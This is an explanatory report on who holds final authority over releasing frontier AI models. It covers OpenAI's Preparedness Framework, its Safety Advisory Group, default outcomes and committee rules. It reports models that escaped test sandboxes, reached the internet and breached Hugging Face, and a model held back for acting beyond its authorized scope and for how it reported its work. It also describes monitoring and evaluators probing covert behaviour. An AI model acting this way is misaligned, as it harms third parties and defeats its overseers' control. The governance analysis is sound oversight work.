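# Who Has the Final Say on Releasing Frontier AI Models

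## How a frontier model reaches release and who takes part

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorized to do and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

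A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing such a model to the public, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities, builds protections around it and shows the results to several groups. Some of these people can decide whether to release the model, while others can only advise. Outsiders often cannot tell who has the power to decide. For example, neither CBS News nor Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, named the person or committee that held GPT-6.1 Astra back.

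Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment makes it available to customers or the public, while internal deployment makes it available to the developer's own staff and systems. Internal use of a model can cause harm long before any customer has access to it.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and residual risk

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models. METR found that nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting a deployment and eight set out conditions for halting development.

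Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards or a new decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. For example, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

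OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets lower thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. There, the definition of risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

A developer can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must add safeguards and check that they work. Some safeguards protect against malicious users. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or give access only to people it has vetted. Others protect against the model itself, for example by restricting its permissions or having people and other AI systems watch what it does. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work,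 from theft. For Critical models, the Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

No set of safeguards removes all the danger, so someone must accept or refuse the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests, testing can measure the failure rate but cannot determine whether it is tolerable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and applying that standard is mostly a matter of judging what is sufficient. The company undertakes to weigh the scale and probability of harm and to leave a safety margin. The level of risk it accepts can also change because of what a competitor does. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably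 dangerous model without similar protections, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that a model whose residual risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not identify who approves it. For details on who governs deployments, the company refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

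### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. In practice, decisions come up more often than that, as they did several times with GPT-6 Astra, which preceded the shelved model.

Developers first train a network on enormous amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards when it succeeds. During this stage, OpenAI now keeps frontier models in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on them to behave as intended. Someone has to decide to start a training run and, less obviously, to let it continue. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*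 (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal was modeled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI called this an aspiration, so the company supports the checkpoint but has only partly built it.

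Staff also make small, fast decisions during training. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, automated detectors watch the model's activity and page staff when it has probably violated a critical security boundary. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Some stoppages are much larger. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post.

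Next, staff test what the model can do. Under the Preparedness Framework, they run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the results as a lower bound because better tools may draw out more capability later. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews tests and safeguards. The SAG then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or more evidence is needed. In Astra's case, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity and immediately required monitoring whenever it used tools. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September,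 after further evaluations.

If an OpenAI model crosses a capability threshold, it needs safeguards, and staff must test them. In a Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each with a protection, record how well the protections worked in testing, and estimate the remaining risk. After reviewing the report, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend deployment, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions. The SAG advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

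At some point before launch, the company's own employees start using the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reported, so a model that misbehaves can reach far more than it could in a sandbox. Models can also harm outsiders earlier, during testing. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development itself.

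OpenAI's written rules reflect this unevenly. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. For Critical models, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Deciding to give staff access to a model can therefore matter as much as deciding to sell it, but draws much less attention.

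External deployment often begins with a small group. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI gave it a "Critical" cybersecurity rating and released it only to vetted customers, with a plan to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A staged release can be paused before each expansion, though each expansion also gives access to more people who might misuse the model.

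GPT-6.1 Astra never reached general release. For models that do, more decisions follow. If a developer later lets customers retrain a model, adds significant features or publishes the weights, the earlier reports may no longer apply, and the Preparedness Framework then requires a new assessment. Publishing the weights is the hardest of these to undo, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Shelving a public launch does not by itself stop employees from using the model. Release is therefore a series of decisions, which different people may make.

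### Who takes part

Evaluation staff run the tests and write the reports. Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of this work stays inside the companies that build the models. She also described an Anthropic paper from that month, which argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A careful team can therefore report no problems with a model that fails later in a conversation. Evaluation staff also depend on the company that wants to release the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a dispute over whether OpenAI still has its team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

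An internal review group reads the evaluators' findings and makes a recommendation. At OpenAI this group is the SAG, though it is a little unclear how strictly its review is required. In the November account, OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review to advance, but also that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Executives receive the recommendation and make the decision. They are also responsible for revenue, launch dates and the usefulness of the product, which can conflict with safety. Jain described one such conflict in GPT-6.1 Astra, between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones. A model that persists through obstacles is more useful, but perhaps also more likely to do things that nobody authorized.

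The board normally oversees what executives decide and may have power to intervene. OpenAI gives this role to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has oversight for European purposes.

Outside evaluators contribute evidence that the company did not produce itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models from partway through training. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing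 on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

The initial assessments focus on training and internal use, so they cover decisions made before a launch. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The objection seems fair given OpenAI's published access terms, which promise only some of the researchers' resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. More access would give the evaluators better evidence but would not by itself oblige anyone to act on it.

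Government agencies contribute testing and technical advice, and some can enforce the law. The AI Security Institute is advisory and writes that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Enforcement can come after the harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit may change how the company handles its next model.

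A week before a launch, evaluators might find a problem, and the review group might read their report and answer "not yet". An executive may agree and delay the launch. But the executive may also disagree, be travelling, or assume that the board will deal with it while the board assumes that the executive already has. If nobody can settle how to respond to a security alarm during training, OpenAI's rule is to pause the activity after half an hour. A release raises the same question at a larger scale. Who must act when reviewers say "not yet", and if nobody does, does the model wait or go out?

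## What makes a decision binding and an actor named

When reviewers say a model should not be released yet, the company may have to obey them or may only have to read what they wrote. A recommendation is advice that the recipient may ignore under both the law and the applicable procedures. A binding decision is a ruling that others must follow unless a stated actor overturns it by a stated procedure. The decision owner is whoever has the authority to make a binding decision and the duty to answer for it. Titles don't reliably identify the decision owner. A "safety review" can mean anything from a right to read a report to a right to stop a launch, so it helps to break authority into smaller powers.

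### Five powers over a release

An adviser gives an opinion that the recipient can set aside. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership on AI in this way, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). Ignoring advice can still hurt the recipient, because advisers can publish their objections or resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

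Someone with the power of prior approval must say yes before a release can go ahead. A veto is the power to stop a release without the power to order one. An approver can also stop a release by refusing to sign, but the two powers have different effects when the person does nothing. For example, if the security chief is ill, a launch that needs her approval waits, but it goes ahead if she only has a veto.

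The power to reverse applies to decisions already made. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can overturn the company's content moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Reversal works less well for AI models, because withdrawing a model does not undo what people did with it in the meantime.

Overseeing a decision means receiving information about it and asking questions, as boards of directors do for most executive decisions. An overseer may be fully informed about a release but have no say in it.

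| Power | When its holder can use it | Can its holder stop a release? | If its holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Before release | No | No effect |
| Approve beforehand | Before release | Yes, by refusing | The release waits |
| Veto | Before release | Yes | The release proceeds |
| Reverse | After release | Only from then on | The release stands |
| Oversee | At any time | No | No effect |

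One body can hold several of these powers. A board of directors that only oversees releases can usually also replace the chief executive, which gives its questions more weight. But replacing an executive is slow and drastic, and a board may not want to go that far over one launch it dislikes, so it helps to ask about each power separately.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "control" only where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a stop do not count. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes final authority as the right to authorize, delay, escalate, deny and later justify an action. The paper is mostly about businesses that use AI, but its inclusion of delay is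 also useful for release decisions. A reviewer who can delay a launch for ten days has more power than an adviser but less than someone with a veto, and the rule that grants this power should state what happens when the ten days end.

### What a full assignment of authority specifies

Suppose a developer adopts this rule. The chief technology officer decides whether to give anyone outside the testing team access to a model that has crossed a capability threshold. She must decide within five working days of receiving the safeguards report. If she doesn't, access stays limited to the testing team. Only the board can overrule her, by a majority of all its members, and she and the board must each record their reasons before anyone acts on the decision.

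The rule specifies seven things: the decision it covers, the event that triggers it, the owner, the deadline, the default outcome, who may override the owner, and the record. If any of these is missing, someone will have to settle it under pressure.

Models are released in stages, so it matters which stages the rule covers. If it applied only to "public release", the company could give the model to its own staff or to two hundred selected customers without asking the chief technology officer. A rule triggered by reviewers' "significant concerns" gives hidden power to whoever judges which concerns are significant. Receipt of a report is a better trigger because people are unlikely to disagree about whether it has happened. But someone must also have a duty to write and send the report, or the deadline never starts.

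An override can mean a decision to proceed against a reviewer's recommendation or a higher body's power to set aside the owner's ruling. The rule has to identify who can override a decision and how hard it is to do so. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company could contract with an outside ethics board to make the board's decisions binding, but let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. For example, the directors would have to vote unanimously to override a unanimous refusal. Even such a contract could not physically force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking it.

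The US government's procedure for approving its own computer systems is a useful model. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *authorizing official* as someone who can formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. This person therefore accepts the residual risk. According to NIST's *RMF Authorize Step*, the official reviews a package containing an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan of action with milestones, and then must determine whether the risk is acceptable.

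Rosenbacke and colleagues would record more about disagreement. They want a record, written before anyone acts on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened. The timing matters because a record written after the launch can show that somebody objected, but not that the objection could have changed anything.

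### How a default outcome can decide

The default outcome is what happens if nobody decides or the reviewers disagree. A dispute over American electricity prices shows how much it can matter.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews wholesale electricity rates in the United States. By law, a proposed rate takes effect after 60 days unless FERC orders otherwise. In 2014 the operator of New England's grid held an auction to secure generating capacity for later years, and the region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Opponents blamed market power and asked FERC to examine the rates. FERC had only four commissioners at the time. Two wanted to investigate whether the rates were reasonable, and two would have approved them. The 60 days ran out, and FERC's secretary issued a notice that the rates had taken effect.

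The opponents sued and lost. Judge Brown (2016), in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, held for a federal appeals court that the deadlocked Commission had not acted, because it had made no collective decision, so the court had nothing to review. Opponents could still challenge the rates through another procedure, but they complained that there they would have to prove the rates unreasonable.

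A tie can also keep things as they are. Brown contrasted FERC, where a tie let new rates through, with the Federal Election Commission. Both agencies decide by majority vote. The election commission has six members, no more than three of them from one party, and it has to dismiss a complaint when they split evenly on whether to investigate.

In 2018, Congress kept the rule that a rate takes effect if FERC's commissioners split two to two or lack a quorum (the minimum number who must take part), but it made that outcome count as an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must now add a written statement of his or her views to the record. The Third Circuit first applied the new provision in *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023). The judges read the commissioners' statements, reviewed the outcome as they would any other FERC order, and upheld it.

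Waiting usually seems the better default for releasing a frontier model, because a developer can release a delayed model later but cannot fully take back a released one. The argument is weaker for a model already in use. If a company finds a flaw in a model that hospitals use every day, switching it off because a committee failed to meet could itself cause harm. The rule-maker has to choose a default for each kind of decision.

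### Who counts as a named actor

A practical test is whether an employee with the reviewers' report could tell who makes the final decision. Some common ways of assigning a decision meet this test better than others.

An individual easily qualifies as a named actor. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a risk owner for each risk, meaning one individual who is personally responsible for managing it. The risk owner is separate from the chief risk officer, who runs the risk process and challenges the decision but does not make it. The weakness of naming an individual is that people resign, fall ill and go on holiday, and a rule that identifies someone only by name needs rewriting when that person leaves.

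Naming an office avoids that problem, because someone normally holds it. "The chief executive" is a named actor as long as everyone can find out who held the post on the day of the decision. "The chief executive or a designee" is less clear. Without a dated, written delegation, the chief executive can later say that the head of product was handling the decision, and the head of product can say that he was only collecting the paperwork. The US Defense Department deals with this by dividing the tasks. Its role description, DoD Cyber Exchange's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative*, assigns managing authorization packages to the shared role but reserves approving them for the authorizing official, so a designee can do most of the work but cannot make the decision.

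A committee whose chair breaks ties can pass the test too, because the employee knows where to send the report and a tied vote still leads to a decision. The rule must also cover the chair's absence and meetings without a quorum, since a casting vote solves neither problem.

Naming a legal entity, such as "the company", as the decision-maker works well in court, because a claimant can sue a company, as California has sued OpenAI, without first finding out which employee approved what. But it is nearly useless to the employee with the report, who already works for the company and needs to know whom to ask.

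"Appropriate governance bodies" does not name an actor, because it doesn't specify which bodies, how many of them must agree, or who judges what is appropriate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon's framework gives a go/no-go decision to "senior leadership". That is a little better, but it still doesn't specify who belongs to the group or how it settles a disagreement.

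### Must the owner be one person?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for a strict answer. They want AI companies, and the organizations that fund, regulate or use their systems, to explain in public who can say no. To count, an answer must contain four things:

- an identifiable decision owner, with defined authority, whom others can ask afterwards why he or she made the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement came or will come into force;
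- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

The date and the number make the answer checkable. The fourth requirement is there because a power that nobody has used or tested may not work, for instance if staff don't know how to carry out the order. The paper gives more weight to how many decisions changed after somebody objected than to the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier checks are failing.

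By this standard, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is only part of an answer, since the news accounts did not name an owner.

The paper is firmest about the owner, who must be "not a committee, function, or title". The concern, a reasonable one, is that responsibility disappears into a group, where every member can point to the others. However, the paper is not entirely consistent, since elsewhere it includes the question of which "named person or body" owned a decision. One of its favoured examples is the poll before a rocket launch, which spreads a veto among many people. Every station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The paper collects fifty such examples from other fields and describes them as illustrations rather than evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. It also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision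 review.

The opposing argument is that a committee can be responsible for a decision if its voting rule and default outcome are set in advance. Schuett and colleagues show how many details need settling. In a committee of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. The committee also needs a quorum, a rule on abstentions, a way to call an urgent meeting, and minutes. With these in place, any pattern of votes leads to a known result. A committee can also bring together expertise that no single executive has, and it keeps working when one member resigns.

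FERC's history suggests that this argument is right but incomplete. In 2014 the Commission already had a quorum, a majority rule and a fixed default. The outcome was clear, but the Commission as a body had no reasons to give for it. The 2018 law added a duty for each commissioner to explain his or her own position. Even with that duty in place, *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly* objected that the Commission's lawyers had defended the merits of a deadlocked case in court when the Commission had never issued an order. Danly thought they should have explained how the statute worked, attached the individual statements, and taken no side.

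A committee can therefore be a proper owner if its rules produce an outcome in every case, including when the vote is tied or no one attends, and if the record shows how each member voted and why. This mostly satisfies Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want people to be unable to avoid individual responsibility by acting as a group. A single owner is still faster, because it is easier to reach one person than to assemble five when a launch is days away.

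### Having to explain and facing a consequence

The definition of a decision owner includes a duty to answer for the decision, which can mean explaining it or facing consequences for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an executive and a board. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls the obligation to explain "answerability" and notes that the consequences can be positive as well as negative.

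A decision-maker can be answerable without being accountable. Suppose an executive overrides the reviewers and writes four careful pages explaining why. If the only people who read them cannot reverse the release, change the rules, reduce her pay or remove her, she has answered for the decision, but the quality of her answer makes no difference to what happens next. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a decision record provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to a response, such as a correction, a change in the institution or, where warranted, a sanction.

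Conversely, a board might dismiss an executive after a disaster without asking what she knew when she approved the launch. She would face a consequence, but the company would learn little about whether her decision was bad or merely unlucky.

Stronger consequences can lead to worse decisions. An executive who expects to lose her job after any accident may choose the option that is easiest to defend over the one that is safest. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging the owner on how she decided: whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and replied to the warning in writing. They concede that this only reduces the problem, and that investigators will not always be able to trace a complex failure to one decision or person.

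Neither answerability nor accountability makes a decision binding. New England's customers had to pay the 2014 rates even though no court could make FERC justify them. Conversely, an advisory group can publish its reasons and resign in protest even if it never had the power to stop anything.

### Four days before a launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model at 9:00 on Friday. On Monday, the developer's reviewers report that the safeguards are insufficient. The model is supposed to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but when a user splits a request into innocent-looking pieces, it helps about one time in twelve. Fixing this would take two weeks. Customers are expecting the model, and the release software will open access automatically on Friday unless someone cancels the release.

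Under the first rule, the chief executive decides after hearing the reviewers' advice. If she reads their report on Tuesday, she can postpone the launch or override the reviewers and go ahead. If she goes ahead, everyone knows whom to ask about it later. But if she spends the week travelling and never opens the report, the rule does not settle whether the model waits, and the software opens access on Friday. Requiring her written approval for every release would close this gap.

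Suppose that the release needs approval from both the chief executive and the head of safety. The chief executive signs on Tuesday, and the head of safety refuses on Wednesday. Someone cancels the automatic launch because the rule requires both signatures. Either person can block the release, but neither can order it alone, so the release waits if they disagree or if one of them doesn't respond. If the head of safety had signed, both would have had to answer for the launch. The protection depends on her keeping her job, because a chief executive who can dismiss her can appoint a successor who is willing to sign.

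When a committee decides by vote, details such as the wording of the motion matter more. Suppose a committee has five members, needs three for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present. One member is away, and the other four split two to two on whether to release a model. If the motion is to release the model, it fails and the model waits. If the motion is to postpone a planned launch, it also fails and the model is released as planned, even though the members hold the same views. A casting vote for the chair would settle the matter, as would a rule that a release always needs a majority in favour.

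The committee also has to meet in time. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board normally requires eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person and two days for a remote one. The developer's committee could meet on Wednesday if it required two days' notice, but would miss the launch if it required eight weeks. They also warn that too high a majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction, which in this case is cautious only if the default is to wait.

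Under the last rule, the reviewers "share their findings with appropriate governance bodies", and the policy does not identify who decides. On Monday they email the report to eleven senior people. The head of product assumes the chief executive will deal with it. The chief executive assumes the board's risk committee will, but the committee does not meet for another two weeks. On Thursday evening, the engineer in charge of the release software checks and finds no instruction to cancel. The model becomes available to the public at 9:00 on Friday, though nobody has overruled the reviewers or concluded that the risk is acceptable.

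If the software had instead required someone to enter an approval, the eleven people would have made the same assumptions, but the engineer would have found no approval and the model would have stayed unreleased. The outcome depends on a setting that an engineer chose months earlier, probably for convenience. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, investigators can question everyone who received the email, and each of them can honestly reply that the decision belonged to someone else.

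## Company rules under which executives decide after advice

Under most developers' published rules, reviewers advise on a release and executives decide. The rules differ in how clearly they identify the executive and in how they handle disagreements between the executive and the reviewers. OpenAI's rule is the most useful to study because it specifies several things that other companies leave vague.

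### OpenAI's decision clause

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Under the framework, Sam Altman or someone he has chosen therefore accepts the residual risk and makes the go/no-go decision on deployment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the company describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, gives advice that leadership can approve or reject.

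OpenAI adds, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot "filibuster". Here that would mean holding up a release by never finishing the review. There is a reasonable case for ruling this out, because a group that can stall a release indefinitely has a veto that nobody chose to give it.

But the clause is broader than it needs to be, because it lets leadership decide without the SAG even when the SAG is ready to meet. OpenAI could have allowed this only in an emergency or when the SAG missed a deadline. The SAG's advice is therefore optional, since the chief executive may reject it or decide before receiving it.

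Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and appoints the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. OpenAI says it wants to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but a member who hopes to be reappointed has some reason not to annoy the executive who will decide. The chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG", so if the members disagree, the chair alone can settle what the group recommends.

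The SAG does have some authority of its own. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides when to request deeper tests of a model that may be nearing the Critical level. It also judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

These early judgements can matter more than the final recommendation. If the SAG concludes that a model is below the thresholds, it can recommend that no further action be taken, and staff may never need to write a new Safeguards Report. If it concludes that the model is above them and the safeguards are inadequate, leadership can still disagree and launch the model.

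OpenAI also asks the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. This probably makes the advice easier to follow. It also means the reviewers have to consider disruption before the chief executive does, so he may receive a recommendation that already contains a compromise.

### What Appendix B leaves open

Appendix B sets no deadline for leadership's decision and no explicit default outcome. If the SAG reports that a High model's safeguards are insufficient and the chief executive doesn't reply, the rest of the framework suggests that the model should wait, because OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. But Appendix B itself addresses inaction only by the SAG, in which case leadership can proceed.

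If the chief executive rejects the recommendation, he can't release the model while admitting that its safeguards are insufficient, because that would break the company's own policy. But he can still approve the release by concluding that the safeguards are sufficient. Since the policy doesn't define "sufficiently" numerically, it limits the reasons he can give more than it limits the releases he can approve.

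He doesn't clearly have to write those reasons down, either. OpenAI says it will document the reports the SAG receives and the SAG's decision and reasoning, but it doesn't require the same of leadership. For major deployments, it promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where necessary. It could keep that promise without disclosing that the SAG had recommended something else.

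Employees can notice an override more easily than outsiders because they can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the policy. This check is useful, but it works only if an employee asks, and it may come too late to affect the launch.

The phrase "a person designated by them" leaves another gap, because Appendix B doesn't require the chief executive to designate that person in writing or to tell the SAG who it is.

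The board can reverse leadership's decision or impose a different course "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. Appendix B doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand, so a release can proceed until the board intervenes.

Leadership also has the final say on amending the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the standard decision-making process. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the rules that constrain him, unless the board steps in.

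### The rewrite OpenAI promised

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first Preparedness Framework, a beta version that set up the SAG, on 18 December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, contains the clause described above. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

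The August announcement described new monitoring and security measures but did not change who decides. On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training. Its account of 18 November again referred to review by the SAG and oversight by the board's committee. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by then, so Appendix B seems to remain in force.

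The delay matters because OpenAI did not design the 2025 version for Critical models. The company wrote in that version that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, apparently without having published the update. This is not a clear breach, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, but the company was deciding on its most dangerous model under rules it had expected to replace first.

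OpenAI commits more firmly to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The framework's appendices give examples only for the High standard. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it thought a Critical model required safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from developing certain cyberattacks, and protections that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. After the two-week pause in training, OpenAI had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

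OpenAI wrote the Critical standard, applied it and judged that Astra had passed, all within a few weeks. Working out the standard as it went along arguably met the company's commitment, and may have been unavoidable, since nobody had built such a model before. But OpenAI attributes the judgement only to "we", and it would help to know who made it when the company set and applied the standard so quickly.

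### Legal responsibility in the Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law for covered models in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for which executive can postpone a launch.

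The newer framework improves on Appendix B in two ways. It sets a clearer default, under which OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. It also requires OpenAI to record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. For example, OpenAI might accept a model's risk because the model can't complete an attack without expert help. If a later update lets the model do so, staff can see from the record that a reason for the release no longer holds. This would be harder to spot if the record listed only test scores.

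The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, while OpenAI deliberately left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework. If a model seemed dangerous only because it could manipulate voters, leadership's power over "all final decisions" would probably be broad enough to cover its release. It is less certain that the SAG would advise on the release, because Appendix B directs the SAG to the Preparedness Framework's risk categories, and the newer framework calls for the SAG's recommendations only "as available and appropriate".

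It is also unclear who approves changes to OpenAI's newer framework, because the section titled "Update and approval process" doesn't identify anyone who has to approve them. The section lists who may propose an update, including the SAG, the general counsel and the head of safety systems. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates then go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish subsidiary's board "for oversight". OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

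### How other developers assign the decision

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision on deploying a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They decided together after reviewing reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

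The rule seems to let either officer stop a release by refusing to agree. This gives the safety side more power than OpenAI's SAG has, at least on paper. As with any two-signature rule, the second officer keeps that power only while they keep the job. Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, also dropped a pledge to pause, so version 2 is better evidence of how a two-person rule can work than of Anthropic's current procedure.

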